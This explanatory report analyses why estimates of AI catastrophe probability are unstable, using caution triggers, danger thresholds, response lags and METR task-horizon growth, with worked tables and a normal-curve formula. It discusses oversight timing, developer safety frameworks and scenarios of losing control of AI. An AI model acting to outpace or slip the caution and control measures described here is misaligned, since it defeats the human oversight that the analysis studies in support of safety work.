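# Caution triggers, danger thresholds and the instability of AI catastrophe estimates

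## What are a caution trigger and a danger threshold?

A headline probability of AI catastrophe is a single estimate, from a forecaster or a risk model, of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause harm on a very large scale. Definitions of the harm vary. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, refers to incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses a monetary threshold, either a nontrivial likelihood of damage above $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of damage above $10 billion. On either definition, the estimate depends on how people respond as well as on the technology, because they can secure dangerous systems, restrict access to them or halt their development before the harm occurs. A forecaster who gives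 a low figure may doubt that AI will ever become that dangerous, or may expect people to react in time.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 90 per cent chance that dangerous systems will arrive, a 10 per cent chance that safeguards will be missing when they do, and a 50 per cent chance that unguarded systems will then lead to catastrophe. Leaving aside catastrophes that happen despite safeguards, the headline probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 4.5 per cent. If the chance of missing safeguards is 60 per cent instead, the headline probability rises to 27 per cent, although the forecaster's view of the technology is the same. A reader who sees only the headline probability cannot tell which assumption about safeguards the forecaster made.

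That premise depends on whether caution comes into force before or after AI systems become dangerous. Each of these happens at some capability level, which is a point on a single scale of how capable AI systems are.

### The two levels

The trigger, T, is the capability level at which a developer, a government or society starts to impose serious caution. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has set one for itself. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes it as the point where the company's AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of AI progress into one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.) By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

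People have to judge whether AI has reached a trigger like this, and they can disagree. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment in which Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative,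 so outsiders are badly placed to settle the disagreement.

The danger threshold, D, is the capability level at which systems become able to cause a catastrophe if that caution is not in force. One of Karnofsky's examples is a model that can guide someone without expertise through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that does catastrophic damage. He judges the damage after allowing for society's countermeasures. A model that excels at fraud might do limited harm if early incidents led banks to invest in better detection. Shah and colleagues similarly argue that AI that quickly patches vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure could keep cyberattackers from doing severe harm even when they have access to a dangerous model. Better defences therefore raise the danger threshold even if the models stay the same.

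An institution sets its caution trigger, while the danger threshold depends on AI systems and the world's defences against them. A company's board can move its trigger in an afternoon by rewriting a policy, but that won't change what a given model can help a poisoner do.

People tend to treat caution triggers and danger thresholds as the same thing. Karnofsky, for example, calls a capability a "tripwire" if it could pose catastrophic risks and would therefore prompt costly safety measures, so a single capability level marks both the danger and the response. This can work because the commitments he describes require the measures to be ready by the time AI reaches that level. But someone then has to start preparing them at a lower capability level, which is the caution trigger as this report uses the term.

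### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

T and D are levels of capability, not risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains the difference. A risk threshold limits the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. For example, American aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold specifies something a model might be able to do and requires extra safety measures once it can. Capability is easier to evaluate than risk, but it is only a proxy, because risk also depends on the number and competence of malicious actors and on how well society has prepared.

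Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, map how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, and then find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. In effect, it would estimate D before choosing T. They add that companies in 2024 mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglected how likely that harm was, which can make thresholds stricter than necessary.

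### The task horizon

The worked examples express both levels as task horizons. A model's task horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates it. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human working time. The task horizon is the working time at which that curve crosses 50 per cent.

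AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for two hours. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks around that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

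Task horizons have grown exponentially, so it makes sense to measure their growth in doublings. METR (2026), in its January figures, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, a gain of 2.4 doublings. The estimated doubling time depends on where the fit begins. METR found about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, also gives four months. The examples use this round figure, which means three doublings, or an eightfold increase, per year. At 89 days the horizon would grow about seventeenfold in a year. That fit is weaker evidence of a lasting rate, because it covers the shortest period and METR printed no confidence interval for it, but it describes the most recent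 models in the series.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human working times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or almost five months of progress if horizons double every four months.

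A single scale also simplifies many separate capabilities. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Success rates differ widely even within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded on their own in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark horizons with records of real work. At 80 per cent success, it finds task lengths of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while projections from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, but that adjustment is unlikely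 to explain a gap of about five doublings.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. In November 2026, its researchers published a new round of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, this round added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

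Anthropic's trigger concerns the speed of AI research, while Karnofsky's example of danger concerns advice on weapons. Placing both on the task horizon assumes that the two abilities improve together, which they may not. The scale can show how an estimate changes when the trigger or the threshold moves, but it does not establish that a model with a particular horizon can help build a weapon.

Some developers instead use effective compute as a capability scale. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same computation. Developers can calculate it early, but it has the same weakness as plain training compute, which Koessler and colleagues consider a very imperfect proxy for risk.

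### Response lag, overshoot and net margin

Caution takes time to arrive. A company has to build its security measures, and a government has to pass a law and staff an office to enforce it. The response lag, L, is the time between reaching the trigger and having the caution in force. Capability goes on growing meanwhile, and the overshoot is the capability gained during the lag: the growth rate, g, times the lag. Subtracting it from the distance between the two levels gives the net margin:

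net margin = D − T − gL

A positive net margin means that caution is in force before systems become dangerous. A negative one means that it comes too late.

Suppose institutions start to act when the task horizon reaches one working week, danger begins at 16 working weeks, and the response takes a year. The two levels are four doublings apart. The results for METR's three growth rates are as follows.

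| Period of the fit | Doubling time | Overshoot in one year | Net margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 doublings | +2.1 doublings |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 doublings | +1.2 doublings |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 doublings | −0.1 doublings |

The trigger, the danger threshold and the lag are the same in every row, but the choice of starting year determines whether the response arrives in time. The growth rate may also change during the lag. METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic on a different capability index, but if a doubling of pace carried over to the task horizon, three doublings a year would become six and the net margin in this example would fall from +1 to −2. Shah and colleagues warn that such acceleration would leave very little calendar time to notice problems and react. They propose using forecasts of when models will reach a threshold to prepare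 safety measures in advance, which shortens the lag if the forecasts are right.

A safety buffer is a gap deliberately left between the caution trigger and the danger threshold. It must be larger than the overshoot for caution to be in force before the danger threshold is reached.

In practice, caution may come by degrees, although the definition so far treats it as either in force or not. The response function gives the amount of caution in force at each capability level. It can be a step function, which goes from no caution to full caution at a single point, or a ramp, which rises gradually. Other industries often use something between the two. Koessler and colleagues describe regulators who set one limit above which a risk is unacceptable, and a lower one above which operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

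### Standard deviation and the normal curve

Nobody knows the net margin exactly, so a forecaster can at best say which values are plausible and how plausible each one is. The spread, s, is the standard deviation of the net margin, which measures how widely these values scatter around their average. To calculate it, we square each value's distance from the average, average the squares, and take the square root. A small s means the values are close together. The spread combines the uncertainty about the trigger, the danger threshold and the lag.

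The normal curve is bell-shaped and symmetrical, with its peak at the average. About 68 per cent of the area under it lies within one standard deviation of the average and about 95 per cent within two. That leaves about 16 per cent more than one standard deviation below the average, and about 2 per cent more than two below. If a forecaster's average for the net margin is +2 doublings and the standard deviation is also 2 doublings, zero is one standard deviation below the average. The chance that the margin is below zero, meaning caution comes too late, is then about 16 per cent.

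Counting in doublings suits this symmetrical curve. METR's January confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320. That interval is lopsided in minutes but closer to symmetrical in doublings, extending 0.9 below the estimate and 1.2 above it. Uncertainty about catastrophe may not have the same shape, and a forecaster who gives more weight to extreme surprises would want a curve with thicker tails.

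### Two forecasters

Suppose two forecasters agree about the growth rate, the danger threshold, the response lag and the harm that unguarded systems would do, and both put the spread at one doubling. They disagree only about the trigger. One expects institutions to act 1.5 doublings earlier than the other does, which is about six months of progress at one doubling every four months. That forecaster's average net margin is +1.3 doublings, and the other's is −0.2. With the 90 and 50 per cent figures from the opening example, their headline probabilities are about 4 and 26 per cent respectively.

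Knife-edge sensitivity is a large change in the headline probability caused by a small change in the net margin when that margin is near zero. It can lead two careful forecasters who agree on nearly everything to very different probabilities. Someone who saw only the two headline probabilities might suppose that the forecasters held opposite views of AI.

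## Why does the probability jump when the trigger passes the danger threshold?

Knife-edge sensitivity is most extreme when a forecaster claims to know both levels exactly, so that case is the best place to see where it comes from. If growth is steady, caution is in force once capability reaches T + gL, the trigger plus the overshoot. If that level lies below the danger threshold, the headline probability is r, a small residual for catastrophes that happen despite safeguards. Otherwise it is q, which is much larger:

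headline probability = r if T + gL < D, and q otherwise

The larger figure, q, is the chance that dangerous systems arrive multiplied by the chance that unguarded systems then lead to catastrophe. If those chances are 80 and 50 per cent, q is 40 per cent. In the opening example, the forecaster also needed a probability that safeguards would be missing, and could have chosen either 10 or 60 per cent. Someone who knows T, D, g and L knows whether the safeguards will be ready in time, so the probability that they are missing is either zero or one, and the headline probability must jump straight from r to q.

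### Danger at 160 hours, trigger at 80

Suppose danger begins at a task horizon of 160 hours, which is four working weeks, and institutions start to act at 80 hours, one doubling lower. Suppose also that horizons double three times a year, r is 2 per cent and q is 40 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at 160 hours.

With a response lag of three months, the overshoot is 0.75 doublings, caution takes effect at a horizon of about 135 hours, and the headline probability is 2 per cent. With a lag of five months, the overshoot is 1.25 doublings, caution takes effect at about 190 hours, and the headline probability is 40 per cent, 20 times as high. The jump occurs at a lag of four months because that is how long the horizon takes to double.

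Changing the lag affects the estimate only if it crosses that line. Lags of one month and three months both give 2 per cent, while lags of five months and two years both give 40 per cent. A forecaster who tried every lag from one month to three would get the same estimate each time and might wrongly conclude that it was robust.

Lowering the danger threshold can cause the same jump. If the lag stays at three months but attackers find better tools, so that danger begins at 130 hours instead of 160, the distance from the trigger to the threshold falls to 0.70 doublings, slightly less than the overshoot of 0.75. Caution then comes six days late, and the headline probability is 40 per cent again. The threshold has moved by only 0.3 doublings. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extended three times as far below the central estimate, even though its staff could test that model directly.

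The four quantities affect the result only through the net margin, so a change in one can make up for a change in another. An institution with the five-month lag is a quarter of a doubling short. The probability would return to 2 per cent if the institution set its trigger below 67 hours or cut its lag to less than four months. It would also do so if better defences raised the danger threshold above 190 hours, or if growth were slower than 2.4 doublings a year.

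### Faster growth uses up a fixed gap

The gap between 80 and 160 hours is one doubling, so institutions have one doubling time to respond, which is 196, 131 or 89 days depending on which of METR's three growth estimates is correct.

| Doubling time | Headline with a three-month lag | Headline with a five-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2% | 2% |
| 131 days | 2% | 40% |
| 89 days | 40% | 40% |

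At the fastest rate even the three-month response is too slow, by about two days.

Growth that speeds up during the lag can have the same effect. If the growth rate rises steadily from three doublings a year to six over the three-month lag, the overshoot is 1.125 doublings instead of 0.75. A forecaster who used the growth rate on the day of the trigger would report a probability of 2 per cent, when the model gives 40 per cent.

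Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds a similar effect in a model of two countries that agree to pause AI development. The gap in that model is between a leader and a rival that might secretly continue development, but the arithmetic is similar. At the start of the pause, the rival would need 12 months to catch up. Two years later it would need only 5.74 months because both countries have kept installing computers, even though neither has gained any capability. The time left to respond is the catch-up time minus the delay in acting, so a government that takes six months to act would have six months to spare at the start but would be about a week too late after two years. Gan's numbers come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates of any real country's position.

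### Separate model releases can jump the gap

The horizon of the best available model rises in jumps, each time someone releases a better model. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months and horizons double three times a year. Each model then has 2.8 times the horizon of the one before. If one model has a horizon of 50 hours, the next has 141, which is past the trigger but below the danger threshold. The first dangerous model, at 400 hours, comes six months later, so even an institution with a five-month lag is ready for it.

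If the first model has a horizon of 70 hours instead, the next has a horizon of 198 hours. It passes the trigger and the danger threshold on the same day, so a response that begins that day is too late. This happens whenever the last model below the trigger has a horizon of more than about 57 hours. The range from 57 hours to the trigger is half a doubling wide and each release covers 1.5 doublings, so someone with no idea where the releases will fall should give this a one in three chance. Their headline probability would then be about 15 per cent. Someone who knew where the releases would fall would put it at either 2 or 40 per cent.

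Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use the term "control lag" for cases in which important changes to AI systems come faster than people can assess them and respond. In the 70-hour example, the response takes five months and the releases are six months apart, so there is no control lag, but caution still comes too late. They acknowledge that the size of each change matters as well as its timing. They add that a developer can postpone deployment until the response is ready. Delaying deployment works against misuse by members of the public, provided the developer tests the model before release, but it does less to prevent theft, since a thief can steal an unreleased model.

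Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for gaps of this kind. Its "critical capability levels", a company's version of D, mark where a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. Lower "alert thresholds" are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, introduced a safety buffer in the framework's first version in 2024 to cover the time between evaluations. If progress is too fast for the buffer, staff may test more often or move the alert thresholds.

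The weak point is that staff first have to notice the faster progress. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave these arrangements 10 per cent for evaluation frequency. It objects that by the time anyone notices a capability jump, the jump may already be too large for mitigations. It also criticises the company for not explaining what the buffer is.

Poor tests lengthen the lag further. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models an evaluator trying to detect when AI crosses a fixed line on a scale of danger. It measures the delay in units of AI progress, so the delay directly shows how far AI has passed the line. In the paper's invented example, good tests detect the crossing 0.5 units late on average. Tests with a quarter of the detection rate detect it 1.5 units late and miss it completely in almost 10 per cent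 of cases. If one unit equalled one doubling, the delay with the weaker tests would use up the whole gap between 80 and 160 hours before anybody had begun to respond. If evaluators place the line above the range that their tests cover well, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80 per cent.

### Forecasters who each use one best guess

A forecaster who puts a single best guess for each quantity into this model can report only 2 per cent or 40 per cent. If two people disagree only about whether the lag is three months or five, one will therefore report 2 per cent and the other 40. They could also disagree about the trigger because they have read different companies' policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the levels at which three developers require extra protection against cyberattacks. The same AI system could reach OpenAI's "High"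 level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, and Anthropic's policy no longer contained a cyber threshold.

Group forecasts can jump too. Suppose that six of 11 forecasters expect caution to arrive in time and put the probability of catastrophe at 2 per cent, while the other five do not and put it at 40. The median is 2 per cent. If one of the six then decides that the response will take five months instead of three, the median rises to 40 per cent, while the mean rises only from 19 to 23. Reporting only the median would make one person's small revision look like a large shift in the group's view.

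A probability based only on the best guess also doesn't show how narrow the expected margin is. A forecaster who expects a net margin of +0.05 doublings reports the same 2 per cent as one who expects +5, although the first would probably admit that caution could easily come too late. Forecasters who allow for uncertainty about the levels can report figures between 2 and 40 per cent.

Published headline probabilities differ widely. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites medians of 5 to 10 per cent from surveys of AI researchers, 25 per cent from the group Samotsvety Forecasting, and 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project, another forecasting group. These estimates cover different events and periods, so assumptions about caution can't explain all of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project's own estimates are easier to compare with each other. Its 75 per cent figure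 assumes development at full speed, and it expects about 40 per cent if the government caps each company's risk on the advice of independent assessors.

### What if danger has no sharp line?

A sceptic could reply that the jump is an artefact of the model, which treats 159 hours as safe and 160 as dangerous. Real danger probably grows gradually. Risk depends partly on the attackers, as Koessler and colleagues point out, and a skilled team may be able to do with a weaker model what a novice could do only with a stronger one. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the damage it does, and none of these has to jump at a particular capability level.

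Suppose, then, that danger rises in a straight line over one doubling centred on 160 hours, from zero at 113 hours to its full extent at 226. The headline probability then depends on how much of that rise has happened when caution comes into force. If a quarter of it has, the probability is the residual 2 per cent plus a quarter of the 38 points between r and q. The table compares this with a sharp threshold and with a slower rise over four doublings.

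| Response lag | Caution in force at | Sharp line | Rise over one doubling | Rise over four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 113 hours | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| 3 months | 135 hours | 2% | 11.5% | 19% |
| 4 months | 160 hours | 40% | 21% | 21% |
| 5 months | 190 hours | 40% | 30.5% | 23% |
| 6 months | 226 hours | 40% | 40% | 26% |

If danger rises over one doubling, the probability increases steeply instead of jumping. Going from a three-month lag to a five-month lag still adds 19 percentage points, half as much as before. Moving the centre of the rise from 160 hours to 130 doubles the three-month figure, from 11.5 to 23 per cent. The exact shape of the rise matters little here. Sienicki and Sienicki use an S-shaped logistic curve, not calibrated to any evidence, to illustrate how harm can increase steeply without a true break. If such a curve goes from 10 to 90 per cent of full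 danger over the same doubling, the results for three and five months are again 11.5 and 30.5 per cent.

The sceptic's case is much stronger if danger rises over four doublings, from 40 hours to 640. Each extra month of lag then adds only about 2.4 percentage points, so small disagreements about timing no longer produce very different estimates. But a trigger at 80 hours then comes after danger has begun to rise, so even an institution that responded instantly would face a headline probability of 11.5 per cent.

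How gradual the rise is depends on how AI contributes to harm. An attack usually has several stages, and Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each. Suppose there are six stages and better AI raises the chance of success at each from 50 to 90 per cent. The chance of the whole attack succeeding then rises from under 2 per cent to 53 per cent, a much steeper rise than at any single stage. If one stage stays at 5 per cent because AI cannot help with it, the overall chance reaches only about 3 per cent. Anterola and colleagues think that physical obstacles and the need for hands-on laboratory skill still limit biological attacks in this way, but that AI tools and laboratory automation are weakening both barriers. Danger could therefore rise slowly for a long time and then quickly once the last barrier is overcome.

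Gan's paper on risk ceilings contains a scenario with no danger threshold. Over 18 months, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts, and the monthly risk of losing control of it rises smoothly. Three quarters of the cumulative risk falls in the last three months. If perfect caution came into force just before those three months, the probability of catastrophe would be about 29 per cent; if it came into force at the end of them, the probability would be 75 per cent. Gan assumed this concentration of risk, so the scenario is not evidence of how steeply real danger would rise. It does show that a three-month delay can add 46 percentage points without a sharp threshold. Most of the steepness comes from the speed of progress, which increases 28-fold over the scenario, while the risk per unit of capability increases ninefold.

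Other theorists assume a real discontinuity. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) sets losses at zero below a critical value of some unspecified property of an AI system and has them jump above it, so small changes near that value greatly alter the chance of extreme losses. In the paper's worked example, however, the system's state changes with the square root of the distance past the critical value, so it changes very steeply at first but starts from zero and does not jump.

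The known-threshold model also exaggerates the jump through a simplification: it treats caution that comes two days late the same as caution that comes two years late. This is reasonable if the harm is immediate and irreversible, as when a developer publishes a dangerous model that nobody can recall, but it is poorly suited to harm that builds up with use. Gan separates the risk that accrues each month a model is in operation from the risk that comes with each gain in capability. If unguarded systems carried only the monthly risk, and it led to catastrophe within one month 40 per cent of the time, a two-day delay would add about 3 points to the headline probability instead of 38.

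## What happens when both thresholds are uncertain?

In the example with a trigger at 80 hours and danger at 160, the net margin is +0.25 doublings with a three-month lag and −0.25 with a five-month lag, so the headline probability is either 2 or 40 per cent. A forecaster who is unsure of the levels can't simply pick one of these results, because both remain possible. The headline probability becomes an average of r and q, weighted by the chance that caution comes too late:

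headline probability = r + (q − r) × chance that caution comes too late

If r, the risk that remains despite safeguards, is 2 per cent and q, the risk when safeguards are late, is 40 per cent, a forecaster who thinks late and timely caution are equally likely would report a risk of 21 per cent.

### The formula

Suppose the forecaster's beliefs about the net margin follow a normal curve. Its mean is μ (the Greek letter mu) and its standard deviation is the spread, s, so a margin of zero, below which caution comes too late, lies μ/s standard deviations below the mean. The function Φ (capital phi) gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a given point, counted in standard deviations from the mean. The chance of late caution is therefore Φ(−μ/s), and the headline probability, P, is:

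P = r + (q − r)Φ(−μ/s)

If μ and s are both 2 doublings, the Φ term is Φ(−1), or about 16 per cent. P is then 2 per cent plus 16 per cent of the 38 percentage points between r and q, or about 8 per cent.

The mean is the average danger threshold minus the average trigger minus the overshoot. The spread takes one more step. A forecaster's guess at each level contains an error, and the error in the distance D − T is the error in D minus the error in T. Squaring that difference gives the two squared errors minus twice their product. Averaging over everything the forecaster considers possible gives:

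s² = σT² + σD² − 2ρσTσD

Here σT and σD (sigma) are the standard deviations of the trigger and the danger threshold. Their correlation, ρ (rho), ranges from −1 to +1. It is positive if the trigger tends to be lower than expected when the danger threshold is also lower than expected, and zero if the two errors are unrelated. If σT and σD are both 1.5 doublings and ρ is zero, s is the square root of 4.5, or about 2.1 doublings.

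This version assumes that the forecaster knows the lag and the growth rate. If the lag is uncertain but unrelated to the two levels, it adds g²σL² to s², where σL is the standard deviation of the lag. At three doublings a year, a standard deviation of four months equals one doubling, which raises s from 2.1 to 2.3. Uncertainty about the lag also tends to be skewed towards long delays, because a law can arrive a year late but the lag can't be negative. If a response takes three months with a probability of 75 per cent and a year with a probability of 25 per cent, the average lag is 5.25 months. Using this distribution instead of a fixed lag of three months lowers μ by almost 0.6 doublings and increases s.

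Uncertainty about growth matters more the longer the lag is. Treating METR's three growth estimates as equally likely adds a standard deviation of 0.9 doublings for a one-year lag, but only 0.2 for a three-month lag.

Structural engineers use the same calculation to decide whether a beam will hold. In lecture notes at Seoul National University, Song defines a safety margin as a structure's resistance minus the load on it, so the structure fails when the margin is zero or less. If resistance and load are both normally distributed, the failure probability depends only on the margin's mean divided by its standard deviation. Engineers call this ratio the reliability index, and JCSS's *Annex C*, part of a model code for structural safety, gives the standard conversion between the index and the failure probability. The equivalent ratio in the AI case is μ/s. Engineers can test steel and weigh lorries,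 however, whereas the trigger and the danger threshold are largely matters of judgement.

### How steep is the edge?

The table shows what the formula gives for the two margins in the opening example.

| Spread, s | Headline at μ = +0.25 | Headline at μ = −0.25 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 doublings | 2.2% | 39.8% | 37.5 points |
| 0.5 doublings | 13.7% | 28.3% | 14.6 points |
| 1 doubling | 17.2% | 24.8% | 7.5 points |
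| 2 doublings | 19.1% | 22.9% | 3.8 points |

If someone knows the margin to within a tenth of a doubling, their estimate still jumps by almost the full amount. With a spread of two doublings, the same disagreement about the lag changes the estimate by less than 4 points.

The headline probability changes fastest at the edge, near μ = 0, because the slope of Φ is the height of the normal curve, which peaks at the mean at 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. Changing μ by one doubling changes μ/s by 1/s, so near μ = 0 the headline probability changes by about 0.4(q − r)/s per doubling. At s = 2, this is 7.6 percentage points per doubling. At s = 0.1, it is about 15 points per tenth of a doubling, which takes 12 days if horizons double every four months.

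The slope applies only when the margin is close to zero. Four-fifths of the total change happens within about 1.3 spreads on either side of zero. For s = 0.1, this range is a quarter of a doubling wide, and growth at that pace crosses it in a month. For s = 2, it is about five doublings wide and takes 20 months to cross. Small changes in the margin can therefore cause large swings in the estimates of forecasters who claim to know it precisely. Most forecasters would not claim that, and their estimates will look much steadier.

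### A stable average and a settled question

A forecaster with μ = +0.25 and s = 2 reports a 19.1 per cent probability of catastrophe. In this model, that figure is a weighted average of two cases, and the probability is 19.1 per cent in neither. There is a 55 per cent chance that caution comes in time, in which case the probability is 2 per cent, and a 45 per cent chance that it comes late, in which case the probability is 40 per cent.

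Engineers meet a similar difficulty when they replace a slow simulation with a quick machine-learning approximation. The approximation has errors, so the failure probability is uncertain too. *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates* (2025) calls this a "probability of a probability" problem and averages over both kinds of uncertainty to get a single figure. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020) keeps them separate. It treats the failure probability as a random quantity while engineers' knowledge of the structure is incomplete, and the usual single figure is its mean. A forecaster could do the same and report a mean of 19 per cent with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

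Suppose researchers could measure the net margin with a standard error of half a doubling. If they found a margin of +1 doubling, the forecaster's headline probability would fall from 19.1 to 2.9 per cent. If they found −1, it would rise to 38.9 per cent. Before seeing the result, the forecaster should think there is about a 73 per cent chance that the new figure will be either below 5 per cent or above 37 per cent. Weighted by their probabilities, the possible new figures still average 19.1 per cent, so the forecaster has no reason to change the estimate in advance. A headline probability may therefore have stayed near 20 per cent for years only because nobody has learned much about the margin.

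Another forecaster might reach 19 per cent because they are sure caution will come in time but think safeguards fail about a fifth of the time even when in force. Measuring the margin would not help this forecaster, though testing the safeguards might change the estimate a great deal. Broccardo and Royset make the equivalent point about structures, that two systems can have the same failure probability yet fail in quite different ways, with different severity in the worst cases.

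Getting good evidence may require delaying benefits or taking risks. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, which means scaling a technology up to see what happens, from learning by waiting, which means keeping it at its present scale while more about its effects emerges over time. Scaling up brings people closer to the systems they want to learn about, but it reduces the margin of safety, and in the model it is irreversible. They propose a cap on how far a developer may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. They prove that such a cap gives the best worst-case result across all the ways the developer might be learning privately. Their technology is either beneficial or harmful at every scale, so the proof doesn't directly cover a danger threshold at an unknown level. But it supports regulating the speed of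 approach in its own right while the threshold remains unknown.

An average is also a poor basis for a guarantee. In Gan's paper on risk ceilings, a regulator has to write the rules before anybody knows how productive safety research is, and a promise counts as a guarantee only if it holds at every productivity the regulator cannot rule out. In the paper's scenario, the regulator can keep both a ceiling on monthly risk and a 12-month limit on delay only if productivity is at least 0.57 times the value Gan fitted. If the regulator gave equal odds to 0.4 and 1.6 times that value, the average would equal the fitted value, but there would be a 50% chance of having to break one of the two promises. The normal curve never reaches zero, so no finite margin can satisfy Gan's standard unless someone can rule out the most extreme values.

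### More uncertainty can raise or lower the estimate

In this model, whether uncertainty about AI is a reason to worry more depends on which side of the edge a forecaster starts from.

| Spread, s | Headline at μ = +2 | Headline at μ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 doublings | 2.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 doubling | 2.9% | 39.1% |
| 2 doublings | 8.0% | 34.0% |
| 4 doublings | 13.7% | 28.3% |

If a forecaster expects caution to arrive two doublings early, a wider spread puts more of the curve below zero and raises the headline probability. For a forecaster who expects it two doublings late, a wider spread lowers the probability because caution becomes more likely to arrive in time. As the spread grows, both estimates approach 21 per cent, which is halfway between r and q. Two forecasters could therefore read the same paper on how uncertain the thresholds are and justifiably revise their estimates in opposite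 directions.

This convergence can look like agreement. If an optimist and a pessimist both adopt a spread of four doublings, their estimates differ by less than 15 percentage points, even though their expectations about the margin still differ by four doublings. An estimate around 20 per cent may reflect the choice of r and q more than anything either forecaster knows about AI. If q were 80 per cent instead of 40, the halfway point would be 41 per cent.

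The table holds μ constant while s changes. This is reasonable if only the forecaster is uncertain, but less so if developers and governments are uncertain too, because their uncertainty affects when they act.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this with 500 students, who played for real money in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought earned each group member €0.05, but if the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. The threshold always averaged 150 chips, and only its range varied between versions of the game. When students knew it was exactly 150, eight groups out of ten reached it. When it could lie between 145 and 155, four groups bought enough chips to be certain of avoiding the loss, and the other six had at least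 a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. When it could lie between 140 and 160, no group avoided the loss.

The reason is that a wider range makes each extra chip worth less to the student who buys it. If the range is ten chips wide, an extra chip within it cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. With the €0.05 return, the chip is worth €1.55, more than its €1 price. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.80, including the return, so a self-interested student stops buying. The break-even width is 15.8 chips. A group that acted as one would buy more chips as the range widened, because it would want to be safe even if the threshold were at the top.

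The same contrast could apply to AI. A single cautious developer who learned that the danger threshold was more uncertain might lower its trigger. Rival developers might instead put off costly measures, because each thinks its own restraint is unlikely to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose σT is 1 doubling, μ is +1, and σD rises from 1 doubling to 2. The wider spread alone raises the headline probability from 11.1 to 14.4 per cent. If the uncertainty also delays the response by a doubling, so that μ falls to zero, the probability rises to 21 per cent, which means the delay adds twice as much as the wider spread.

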